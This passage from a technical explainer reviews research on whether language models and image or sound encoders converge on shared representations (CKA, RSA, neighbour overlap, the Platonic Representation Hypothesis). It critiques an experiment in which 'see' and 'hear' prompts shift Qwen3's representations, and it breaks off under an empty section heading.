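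RSA, the correlation between two models' lists of pairwise similarities, would detect that change. For the six items, it is 0.76 when we correlate ranks, and it rises to 0.79 if the temple and the curry move apart in this way. RSA gives every pair the same weight, and almost all pairs in a large collection are unrelated, so a good part of the score depends on comparisons between unrelated pairs, such as whether soup is less similar to a church than curry is to a fire engine.

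Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, uses the sizes of the similarities and not only their order. It first subtracts averages from each matrix so that every row and column sums to zero. With *K′* and *L′* for the two centred matrices,

CKA = Σ *K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *K′ᵢⱼ*² · Σ *L′ᵢⱼ*²)

CKA is also a cosine, but between two whole matrices. Large matrix entries contribute most to it, so it mainly reflects the broadest divisions in the data, such as the one between food and buildings. Two models can have a high CKA even if their representations differ in which dishes are similar.

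### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The method in the sensory-cue experiments comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors, Cheung and Isola, with the work on cues. Its hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Here the shadows are pictures and texts, and a sufficiently good model of either would recover the same objects behind them.

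Huh and colleagues compared language models with image encoders using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They measured the overlap at every pair of layers and kept the highest value. This overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

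"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a theoretical reason to expect convergence. If a model learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't, the similarity between its representations of two things will approach their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event produced one picture and one text, and neither lost any information, pictures and texts would have the same co-occurrence counts and therefore the same similarities. The argument resembles the one that derives a circle of months from word counts, but it covers pictures as well as text.

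In a small test, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs and computed a layout of colours from these counts alone. This layout roughly matched the one they obtained from language models, and both resembled the perceptual colour space CIELAB. This is good evidence that text and images can contain the same pattern, though colour may be an unusually favourable case. Most pictures contain a lot that no caption mentions, and Huh and colleagues accept that missing information would limit agreement.

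The highest overlap Huh and colleagues found between language and vision was about 0.16, roughly 16 times the chance level, but the two models still agree on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference, and most of the later dispute is about this gap.

### How width and depth inflate scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can score higher without agreeing more.

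CKA depends partly on a model's width, the number of entries in each list. Long lists of random numbers are nearly at right angles to each other, so in a wide model each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Two unrelated wide models therefore produce similar matrices, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For *n* items, each represented by a list of *d* independent random numbers, CKA comes out near *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 4,096 numbers and 1,024 items, that is 0.8 for two models with nothing in common. Real hidden states are less random, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. The chance level for overlap between sets of *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width.

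The other is depth. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer language model with every layer of a 12-layer encoder gives 384 scores. Even if all of them were noise, the highest would be well above the average, and a deeper model would produce more scores to choose from.

Their correction works by shuffling:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the pictures so that each caption has the wrong one. Use the same shuffle for all layers, and compute the score again, with the same search.
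3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the value *τ* that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or zero if the score is below *τ*.

Perfect agreement still scores 1, and any overlap that mismatched pictures could plausibly produce scores 0. For example, if the raw overlap were 0.16 and *τ* were 0.02, the corrected score would be 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other and on little else, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

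*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second half of that conclusion. It points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, the paper joins all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links that the two trees share. This measure is global but ignores distances, and it still rose with capability after the correction. Scores fell steeply when the models also had to agree on the lengths of shared links, or on the distances to shared neighbours. Under a fairly strict requirement, less than 6% of the original score remained in both cases.

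The tree may capture less global structure than it seems to. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up about 88% of those the trees share. The measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. They also question the correction, because it can remove a real trend in CKA when it is applied to the highest score across layers. In the first LLaMA models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's features separately. At a fixed layer, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend.

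It is still unclear whether models converge globally, but neighbour overlap has held up in all of these analyses. Most of the dispute also matters little for experiments with sensory cues. These experiments compare a language model with itself, so width and depth are the same under every prompt, and Wang and colleagues average over layers instead of searching for the best one. Neither width nor depth can therefore make the score under SEE differ from the score without a cue.

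### Coarse and fine agreement

A more serious problem is that what counts as a near neighbour depends on how many items there are. Among 1,024 Wikipedia captions, only a handful may be about cars, so each car's nearest neighbours will include the others, however different they look. Among a million captions, thousands are about cars, so a car's nearest neighbours in an image encoder may be cars photographed from the same angle, while in a language model they may be captions about the same make.

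In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of enlarging the collection in which the models could find neighbours, while keeping the same 1,024 items as queries. They used OpenLLaMA-3B as the language model and DINOv2 as the encoder.

| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Overlap with *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

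The chance level falls too, so 0.008 is still far above chance, but the models now share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind, such as two language models or two image encoders. These pairs kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million items, so the difficulty of finding the same ten items among 15 million does not fully explain why captions and pictures lose agreement. The most likely reason is that language models and image encoders sort similar items by different properties.

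When *k* grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between language and vision hardly changed. Shi and colleagues found much the same, and they attribute at least part of the collapse to the narrower range of distances that a fixed *k* covers. These accounts are compatible. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the standard test measures whether two models put an item in the same broad region. In the larger collection, that region would hold 150,000 items.

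Koepke and colleagues looked for the boundary between coarse and fine agreement in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement between language and vision models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, which mostly reflects broad divisions, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA, which uses the order of all pairs. They then reduced each model's lists to the directions along which the items vary most. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Models of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so those directions were not noise.

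Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis with neighbour overlap in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* and needed more directions. Most of the agreement survived in about 100 dimensions, out of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120, but it collapsed under much stronger compression. The difference is probably because three directions are enough to separate animals from vehicles and buildings, but not to pick ten neighbours out of a thousand. Overlap at the usual setting is therefore coarse, but it measures more than whether items fall into the same three or four large groups.

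Herbst and colleagues also provide the most useful figures for judging how large a score is. On the Wikipedia captions, the best pair of layers, one from Qwen3-8B and one from the image encoder DINOv3, scored 0.143. Two image encoders compared with each other scored 0.538, and two text models scored about 0.5. A realistic maximum for captions and pictures is thus closer to 0.5 than to 1. The agreement appeared mainly in the later layers but never peaked in the last one.

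### What the captions leave out

Some of the gap between language and vision arises because Wikipedia captions are short and often name a person or place without describing the picture. Huh and colleagues had already tested fuller captions. They had a language model summarise very detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths, and found that longer summaries gave higher overlap.

Koepke and colleagues extended this to captions of about 500 words that Google's Gemini wrote for each picture. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words. For the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64, while language models given the same captions agreed with one another at 0.92 to 0.99. Longer captions also didn't prevent the collapse in large collections. These results suggest that missing detail isn't the whole problem.

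The finding is directly relevant to generative representations, which average over text that the model writes about the caption. If a model expands "Nasi goreng Pattaya" into a description of rice and omelette, that description is in effect a longer caption, so overlap should rise somewhat even without a sensory cue.

Caption quality also affects whether more capable language models agree better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia captions and found that recent ones no longer followed this trend when capability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues replied in November 2026 with 21 models and several sets of captions. Agreement correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed descriptions that people had written for the purpose. The correlation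 was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. So the trend continues for recent models if the captions describe what is in the picture, even briefly. It did not appear for scores on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, which makes sense if the shared structure is knowledge about things in the world.

There is less evidence on sound, and it is less encouraging. Koepke and colleagues compared language models with a sound encoder on up to 100,000 recordings. As with pictures, the overlap fell in larger collections when *k* was fixed and held steady when *k* was 1% of the collection. But stronger language models overlapped with the sound encoder no more than weaker ones did. Koepke and colleagues suggest that terse captions may be the reason. This is plausible, since a caption like "a dog barks" leaves out most of what can be heard in the recording.

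How a text model is trained may also matter. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) compares models trained to predict the next token with text models trained to represent altered versions of the same text similarly. On Clotho and AudioCaps, the two sound collections that Wang and colleagues also use, the models trained on altered text agreed better with every sound encoder tested, even when the next-token models were much larger.

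A similar result holds for pictures. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give similar representations to different texts about the same scene. On the 1,024 Wikipedia captions, its overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. They also proved that models trained separately on pictures and on text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both sets of training pairs come from the same scenes and some idealised conditions hold. Their text model did get extra information in training about which texts belong to the same scene. But it can hardly have learned more about the world than the larger model, so its advantage must lie mostly in how it arranges what it has learned. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that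 a language model lacks perceptual information.

### What a rise in overlap can mean

In the example with six captions, suppose a SEE cue lowers the language model's similarity between the temple and the curry from 0.48 to 0.27 and changes nothing else. The lighthouse, at 0.30, replaces the curry as the temple's second neighbour, as in the image encoder. The models now share 10 of 12 neighbours, and the overlap rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

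The language model in this example has only given less weight to Thailand. It has gained no information about how temples or lighthouses look, and it doesn't represent their shapes any more strongly than before. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, of which perhaps a hundred account for the agreement with vision, a cue could produce the same rise in overlap by strengthening those hundred or by weakening the others. A probe for a particular property, such as colour or shape, could help to tell these two causes apart.

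With 1,024 captions and *k* = 10 there are 10,240 neighbours, so a rise of 0.01 in the score means about 100 more of them match. This rise could come from small changes in the neighbours of many captions or large changes in those of a few. It is comparable only with results for the same captions, *k* and encoder.

Neighbour overlap alone also doesn't show whether a model uses its arrangement of captions for anything. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, went further by intervening in the models. They found the direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, that makes it more likely to write "elephant" than "dog". Using a rotation fitted on other words, they mapped this direction into the part of Qwen3-VL-2B that processes images and added it while the model was given a photograph of a dog. The model answered that it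 saw an elephant. Because the rotation was fitted on other words, the two models must share some structure that affects what they write.

The standard test is coarse, so a rise in similarity under a cue most likely means that more captions have moved into the right broad region. For example, a caption about a Thai dish might move away from captions about other things in Asia and toward captions about other food. The rise doesn't show that the model agrees more with the encoder on finer distinctions, such as which of two rice dishes looks more like a third. An experimenter could test that by repeating the comparison with a million captions, or with a thousand captions that all describe food.

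## The experiment with "see" and "hear" prompts

Wang and colleagues used neighbour overlap to compare the effects of three prompts on the same model, Qwen3. They left its parameters unchanged, gave it the same captions under each prompt, and checked which prompt brought its geometry closest to that of an image encoder or a sound encoder. Any difference in scores between prompts must therefore come from the prompt or from what the model writes in response to it.

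### From a caption to a score

The main experiment used Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. For each prompt, the procedure was:

1. Put the prompt in front of a caption and let the model write 128 tokens.
2. Record the hidden state of every new token at every layer, which gives 8,192 lists of numbers.
3. Average these lists into one list of 5,120 numbers.
4. Repeat this for every caption in the collection, then compare each caption's ten nearest neighbours with those of the matching picture or recording.

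With *L* layers, *T* new tokens and *hᵢ*⁽ˡ⁾ for the hidden state of token *i* at layer *l*, the generative representation of a caption *c* is

*z*(*c*) = (1/*LT*) Σₗ Σᵢ *hᵢ*⁽ˡ⁾

Averaging over layers is reasonable because each layer of a language model adds its result to the list it received instead of replacing it, so lists from different layers have a lot in common. Wang and colleagues also scored each layer separately. The cues had the same effect throughout the network, not only in the last layer, where the model prepares its next word. The average over all layers often matched the encoders better than any single layer did. The effect's presence throughout the network is not very surprising, because every layer is processing a reply that already describes sights or sounds.

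The experiment used four collections of captions. Two pair captions with pictures: the Wikipedia captions from the earlier work on convergence (WiT), and summaries of very detailed picture descriptions (DCI). The other two, AudioCaps and Clotho, pair captions with recordings. No collection has both pictures and recordings, so the main experiment tested agreement with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia captions and agreement with BEATs on AudioCaps. The AudioCaps recordings come from AudioSet, which BEATs was trained on, so its training data may have included some of the same clips. It didn't include their captions, so the overlap can't explain an effect of the cue, but Clotho is the more independent test.

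The error bars come from resampling the captions, so they don't cover how much a score would change if the model wrote new replies to the same prompts. But because all three prompts use the same captions, an unusually easy sample should raise all three scores together. The difference between two prompts is therefore probably more certain than their separate error bars suggest.

### What the no-cue prompt already asks for

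The SEE prompt puts "Imagine what it would look like to see" before the caption, and the HEAR prompt puts "Imagine what it would sound like to hear" before it. The no-cue prompt almost certainly contains the word "imagine" too. *Summary* (thehunmonkgroup, 2025), a machine-written digest of the study, gives it as "Imagine:" followed by the caption.

A digest like this would be weak evidence alone that the baseline prompt contained the word "imagine", but the model's replies support it. Without a cue, Qwen3-32B began its reply to a caption about baseball by writing that the user "wants me to imagine a scenario in baseball", and went on to "visualize the setup". Wang and colleagues also discuss whether "imagine" might push the model toward visual description by default, which would be an odd concern if the baseline didn't contain the word.

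The experiment compares a prompt that asks the model to imagine something with one that also names a sense, so it doesn't test the effect of imagining itself. If "imagine" alone already makes the replies more visual, the gap between SEE and the baseline understates the effect of the whole SEE prompt.

The prompts also differ in clarity. The no-cue prompt, "Imagine:" followed by an encyclopaedia entry, is a strange request. The model's reply to the fried-rice caption treats it as a request for information in Indonesian, and its reply to a beetle caption opens with "I need to figure out what the user is asking". The SEE prompt contains a definite question, so the model can start describing sooner. Part of SEE's advantage over the baseline could come from this clarity rather than from sight.

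Comparing SEE with HEAR avoids both problems. The two prompts have the same length and form, and differ only in that HEAR replaces "look" with "sound" and "see" with "hear". This comparison is therefore more reliable for testing whether the particular sense matters.

### Which way the scores moved

Even without a sensory cue, the generative representations, which come from having the model write a reply, agreed with both kinds of encoder better than the single-pass ones did. We would expect this if the reply works as a longer caption. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which used only single-pass representations, underestimated how much language models have in common with sensory encoders.

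The effect of adding a cue depended on which hidden states they used and how long the reply was. They present the scores as charts, and their argument rests mainly on the direction of the changes. For Qwen3-32B, compared with the no-cue prompt, these were:

| Hidden states used | Matching cue (SEE for pictures, HEAR for sounds) | Mismatched cue |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | Lower agreement | Lower agreement |
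| Reply of 128 tokens | Higher | Lower |
| Reply of 256 tokens | Higher | Higher |

The middle row shows the main finding. SEE raised agreement with DINOv2 and lowered it with BEATs, and HEAR did the reverse. The sense named in the prompt therefore matters, because cues that only made the replies clearer or more detailed should have raised both scores.

At 256 tokens, even the mismatched cue beat the baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that sights and sounds share. A visual description of someone snoring mentions a sleeping person, and that detail also helps place the recording near other recordings of sleepers. This is plausible, but the vague baseline could also explain the result. With either cue, the model describes the scene, while without one it may still be discussing what the user wants. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the claim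 that HEAR moves the model away from vision holds for replies of 128 tokens but not in general.

### Why the cues fail before the model writes

Wang and colleagues take the single-pass result to mean that the gain arises during generation. The result supports this, but part of the drop may be a side effect of averaging.

A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the hidden states for the words of the cue are the same whatever caption follows. The single-pass formula averages these hidden states together with the caption's own. The Wikipedia collection includes a caption of four words, "MOLA map of Suess", and the beetle caption, which has more than 100. The eight words of the SEE cue make up two-thirds of the first prompt and about 7% of the second. Because the cue makes up most of a short prompt, the averages for short captions become more similar to each other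 whatever the captions describe. DINOv2's representations of the pictures don't depend on caption length, so agreement should fall.

The no-cue prompt causes much less of this because it adds only a word or so. Averaging over the caption's tokens alone would be a fairer test, because it would exclude the cue's own words while the caption's hidden states could still reflect the cue. The single-pass result is good evidence that a cue doesn't improve the average over a whole prompt, but weaker evidence that the cue doesn't change how the model represents the caption.

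### How the length of the reply matters

Agreement with both kinds of encoder rose as the replies grew from 32 to 256 tokens. The baseball caption shows why shorter replies agreed less. Under SEE, the reply begins by restating the task, including the batter, catcher and umpire, and a 32-token limit would cut it off at about the end of that first sentence. By 128 tokens, it also describes the batter in the batter's box and the catcher's helmet, chest protector and knee pads.

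At 512 tokens, agreement could fall again. Wang and colleagues attribute this to drift away from the caption, and the longer baseball reply does drift. After describing the players, their equipment and the light on the field, it moves on to whether to write from a spectator's point of view and whether to use a wide shot followed by close-ups. Sentences like these could appear in a description of almost any event, so they probably make the representations of different captions more alike.

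The choice of 128 tokens therefore affects the result. At that length, the replies have begun to describe the scene but still contain a good deal of preamble. If the main experiment had used 256 tokens, its central finding would have looked less like a trade-off between the senses and more like a general benefit from asking about either one.

### A dish that the cue helps and a map that it hurts

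The fried rice caption (nasi goreng Pattaya), which moved from a mixture of Asian topics to other plates of food, is among those whose overlap with DINOv2 rose most under SEE. Yet the SEE reply contains surprisingly little about how the dish looks. It has no colour words, and the only shape it mentions, the omelette pouch, was already in the caption. Most of it reads like a recipe, down to the detail that cooks use day-old rice, but that was enough to identify the caption as food. The agreement rose in this case because the reply stayed on the right subject, and a purely visual description might not have done any better.

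"MOLA map of Suess" had the opposite result. MOLA was a laser instrument that measured the height of the ground from a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and Suess is a Martian crater. The no-cue reply explains the instrument correctly and adds that such maps show height "with different colors". It doesn't identify Suess as a place on Mars, but it contains enough about Mars that the caption's neighbours include a topographic map of another Martian crater and a photograph of streaks on the planet's surface.

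The SEE prompt, which told the model to imagine seeing the map, produced the less visual of the two replies. The model used all 128 tokens trying to identify the name, proposing Narnia, then a planet from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, then Dr. Seuss, and never described a map. The new neighbours include a portrait-style caption, "Grotheer in 2018", and a view of a mountain called Planjava.

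A third caption shows how fragile these outcomes can be. It reached the model as "Flag of ntice, Plze-South District", apparently because someone had stripped the accented letters from Únětice and Plzeň. In both replies, the model speculates about a spelling mistake. The no-cue reply still ended up near other Czech and Slovenian civic symbols, while the SEE reply moved partly away from them, toward a mountain and a wine cellar. This shift has no obvious connection to sight. Small differences in how two replies digress can give a caption quite different neighbours, so some of the changes in individual captions are presumably noise, which averages out over a thousand captions.

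Wang and colleagues picked these captions to illustrate large changes, so the captions don't show how often a cue helps. They do suggest that a cue helps when the model has enough information about the subject to describe it, and can hurt when the extra demand leads the model to guess at a name.

### Larger models, other models and other encoders

Across the six sizes of Qwen3, larger models agreed better with the sensory encoders under the matching cue, but this doesn't by itself show that they respond more strongly to a cue. Huh and colleagues had found that more capable language models tend to agree better with image encoders even without cues, so the scores under SEE would rise with size even if the cue added the same amount each time. The relevant measure of the cue's effect is the gap between SEE and HEAR at each size.

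Much of the benefit of scale probably comes from knowledge. A model trained on more text about Mars might have recognised Suess and described the map. A small model told to imagine seeing an obscure beetle can only describe beetles in general, so its replies for different beetles will be nearly the same.

The trend also appeared in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, and with other encoders. The other image encoders included ViT-MAE and ViT-MSN, which learned from images alone, like DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. The other audio encoders included Audio-MAE, EAT and CLAP, the last of which learned from recordings paired with text. The self-supervised encoders matched the language models less closely than CLIP and CLAP did but showed the same pattern, so the effect is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of DINOv2 or BEATs.

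Agreement was lower overall with sound encoders than with image encoders. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEATs learns fine acoustic patterns such as rhythm and timbre, which few words describe, while DINOv2 represents objects and scenes, which people name all the time. When they used a version of BEATs trained further on AudioSet's labels, agreement rose a lot. That fits their explanation, but as with Ngo and Kim's probe, some of the gain probably comes from the labels, which sort sounds by what people call them.

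Training a language model on images may not by itself increase the effect of SEE and HEAR prompts. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used pieces of code and their corresponding images, and found that vision-trained models' hidden states for the code shared no more structure with DINOv2 than those of text-only counterparts did. The study didn't use these prompts on captions, so this evidence is indirect.

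### The lean toward the visual

Wang and colleagues also compared the model's replies with each other, without the encoders. They computed the geometry of the captions under each of the three prompts and tested whether the no-cue geometry was more like SEE or HEAR. The no-cue prompt told the model to imagine the caption without further instructions. At most model sizes, its geometry was more like SEE, even on AudioCaps, where every caption describes a sound.

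The word "imagine" seems to partly explain why the no-cue geometry is closer to SEE. People use the word mostly for pictures in the mind, and when the researchers replaced it with "describe", the no-cue replies lay more evenly between the SEE and HEAR replies. The no-cue geometry was still closer to SEE, though, so the verb can't be the whole explanation. The rest may come from the training text, in which people write far more about what they see than about what they hear. A caption such as "a dog barks" also names an animal, and a natural way to expand it is to describe the animal and where it is.

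The lean weakened in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. On AudioCaps, its no-cue geometry was unlike both the SEE and HEAR geometries, though the change was smaller with "describe". Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a default that favours neither sense, but they call this a preliminary observation.

If the model's representations are already partly visual without a cue, SEE has less room to change them than HEAR does, so a small gain from SEE over no cue wouldn't mean that the model responds less to visual instructions than to auditory ones.

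### The see–hear axis

To show how far apart the two cues push the model, Wang and colleagues reduced each representation to a single number. They averaged the representations of all captions under SEE and did the same under HEAR. The line from the HEAR average to the SEE average gives a direction, scaled to length 1:

*v* = (*μ*_SEE − *μ*_HEAR) / |*μ*_SEE − *μ*_HEAR|

The position of a representation *x* along this axis is the dot product *x* · *v*. If the cues make a consistent difference, most SEE replies will lie toward one end and most HEAR replies toward the other.

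They report two measures of how well the groups separate. Cohen's *d* is the distance between the two group averages, measured in within-group standard deviations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen SEE reply lies further toward the SEE end than a randomly chosen HEAR reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | WiT: Cohen's *d* | WiT: AUROC | AudioCaps: Cohen's *d* | AudioCaps: AUROC |
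|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.95 | 0.92 | 3.14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.13 | 0.94 | 3.10 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.34 | 0.96 | 4.11 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.65 | 0.97 | 4.52 | 1.00 |

These separations are very large, given that psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. The groups were further apart on DCI than on WiT. Wang and colleagues think this is because DCI captions describe many textures and layouts, while many Wikipedia captions consist of names and places, which give the model little to elaborate on for either sense.

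The raw distance between the averages grew much faster with model size than *d* did. On WiT it more than tripled, from 6.6 in the 4B model to 21.0 in the 32B model. But the spread within each group also more than doubled, from about 3.4 to 7.9, so *d* rose by only 36%. The raw distance is a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on how large the numbers in a model's hidden states are.

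A large *d* shows that the two prompts lead to different hidden states, but not that the difference is about perception, since the calculation uses no pictures or recordings. Instructions to answer in French and in German would presumably also produce two well-separated groups. Here the replies often begin by repeating the cue, with phrases like "what it would sound like to hear", and that alone would separate the two groups. The calculation therefore doesn't fully support the name "visual–auditory axis". The evidence that the cues move the model toward sight or sound has to come from the comparison with DINOv2 and BEATs.

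There is also a statistical problem, because Wang and colleagues built the axis from the averages of the same representations they then placed on it, and describe no separate set of captions for testing. A direction chosen to separate two groups will separate them to some extent even when they don't really differ.

Suppose the SEE and HEAR representations were pure noise, with *N* items in each group and *D* independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. In any one dimension, the average of *N* items has a variance of 1/*N*, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/*N*. Adding this up over *D* dimensions gives a squared distance of about 2*D*/*N* between the averages. The axis points exactly along that difference, and the spread of each group along it is still about 1. Therefore

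*d* ≈ √(2*D*/*N*)

With the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-32B and 1,024 captions, this is √10, or about 3.2. Pure noise would therefore give a larger *d* than the 2.65 the model scored on WiT.

That comparison shows that the formula can't apply to the real data with *D* = 5,120. The numbers in a hidden state are correlated, so the representations vary in far fewer than 5,120 independent ways. If the variances along the independent directions are *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions, which should replace *D*, is about (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*². With 100 effective dimensions, noise alone would give a *d* of only 0.44.

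The square of the observed separation is roughly the sum of the squares of the real and spurious separations, at least when the effective dimensions have similar variances. An observed *d* of 2.65 would then correspond to a real one of 2.61 with 100 effective dimensions, and of 2.25 with 1,000. The inflation is probably even smaller, because the SEE and HEAR groups contain the same captions, and anything specific to a caption that is the same under both prompts cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

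The separation is almost certainly real, but the trend with size is harder to interpret. Hidden states in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 numbers, half as many as in Qwen3-32B. If the effective dimensions also doubled, a *d* produced only by noise would rise by a factor of √2 (about 1.41). The observed *d* rose by a factor of 1.36 on WiT and 1.44 on AudioCaps. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since *d* also rose between the 14B and 32B models, whose hidden states have the same width. However, the reported numbers don't rule out some contribution from inflation.

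Either of two simple checks would measure it. The first builds the axis from half of the captions and computes *d* on the other half. The second swaps the SEE and HEAR labels at random within each caption, then rebuilds the axis and recomputes *d*. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how much separation the method produces when the labels carry no information.

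## Whether the shift comes from the words the model writes

A sensory cue can change a caption's representation in two ways. It changes what the model writes, and it remains in the context before the reply, so every hidden state the model computes while writing can draw on it directly. In the main experiment, each reply always followed its own SEE or HEAR cue, so the scores combine both effects.

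We can separate the routes because a hidden state depends only on the model's parameters and the tokens up to that point. For a given model, a caption's representation therefore depends only on the prompt *p*, the caption *c* and the reply *y*.

*z* = *f*(*p*, *c*, *y*)

The software picks the reply's tokens partly at random, but the prompt, caption and chosen tokens together determine the hidden states. If we pasted the reply after the same prompt and caption and had the model read it in one pass, we would get the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors. The cue must therefore act either through the words in *y* or by changing how the model processes those words.

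### Three explanations

One explanation is that the reply adds relevant detail. Longer captions agree better with image encoders, and a reply is in effect a longer caption. SEE would then help because it draws out the facts about appearance that an image encoder responds to, and HEAR would do the same for sound.

The details may also hardly matter, and the cue may select a sensory vocabulary that sorts captions by visible or audible kind. For the caption about *Nomius pygmaeus*, the stinking beetle, the model wrote under SEE that it had no specific details and assumed a small, dark beetle with a hard shell, which is true of thousands of species. This generic description was still enough to bring a hoverfly, a spider and an ant into the caption's nearest neighbours, which had included a buttercup and an abbey without a cue.

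Finally, the cue might change the model's internal state in ways that don't appear in the text. The hidden state for "catcher" might hold more about the mask and padding after a SEE cue, and more about the thud of a ball in the mitt after a HEAR cue, even in identical sentences. Some difference is almost inevitable, because hidden states depend on context. The question is whether it brings the geometry of the captions closer to an encoder's, and by how much.

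More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Change | If detail matters | If vocabulary matters | If the internal state matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace sensory words, keep all other content | Small drop | Large drop | Small drop while the cue remains |
| Use the reply to another caption of the same kind | Large drop | Small drop | No clear prediction |
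| Have an unrelated model read the replies | Gap between SEE and HEAR remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Change the cue, keep the reply | No change | No change | Scores move with the cue |

### Editing the replies

Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on sensory language by removing that language from the replies. They had Qwen3-32B write 256-token replies, then prompted it to rewrite each one, replacing anything to do with sight, sound, smell, touch or taste with neutral words while preserving the event. Agreement with both encoders fell significantly, and they conclude that sensory language is necessary for the gain in agreement.

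But the rewrites removed much more than sensory language. In the rewritten SEE reply about baseball, the catcher is "another individual", the umpire is "a third person", and the helmet, chest protector and knee pads are "protective equipment". "Catcher" helps identify the scene even though it isn't a sensory word, so removing it loses relevant detail, and the detail explanation predicts a large drop too. The rewriting was also uneven, since the rewritten HEAR reply to the same caption still names the batter, catcher and umpire. A better test would remove only the words for colours, shapes, textures and sounds.

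They also tested whether visual words increase agreement with DINOv2 even when the words are irrelevant to the caption. They drew ten visual attributes at random from 45,092 object properties in Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and added them to each Wikipedia caption. Agreement fell, and fell further when the attributes replaced the caption. So visual words alone don't increase agreement with an image encoder, and a cue that only made the model produce irrelevant ones would reduce it.

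This rules out only a crude form of the vocabulary explanation. Under a SEE cue, the model writes similar words for similar captions, such as hard shells for insects and sauces for dishes. Random attributes make similar captions less alike, because two beetles receive unrelated lists. They can also outnumber the words in a short caption. "MOLA map of Suess" has four words, and the random attributes add 10 more.

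A fairer test would give each caption the SEE reply that the model wrote for another item of the same kind, such as a second beetle. If agreement hardly fell, grouping items by kind would explain most of the gain. This seems quite likely, because neighbour overlap at the usual setting mostly measures whether an item is in the right broad region.

In a further control, the model rewrote its SEE replies to be about hearing and its HEAR replies to be about sight. In the baseball scene, for example, it added a creak of leather and the faint clink of a mask. SEE replies rewritten for hearing agreed more with the sound encoders and less with the image encoders, and HEAR replies rewritten for sight showed the opposite change.

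Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that sensory prompts causally steer the representations. The result does show that the original cue's effect doesn't last once the text changes, as we would expect if the words matter most. But the prompt for the rewrite asked for the other sense, so it was a new cue. The instruction and the words changed together, as in the main experiment, so we would expect the same switch under the state explanation too.

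The switch from HEAR to SEE worked even though a HEAR reply may leave out much of the visual detail. The baseball reply still names the batter, catcher and umpire, and the model can add a grip on the bat or a crouch behind the plate from what it has learned about the game. A reply with few visual words can therefore still give a reader enough to reconstruct the scene.

### Changing the instruction

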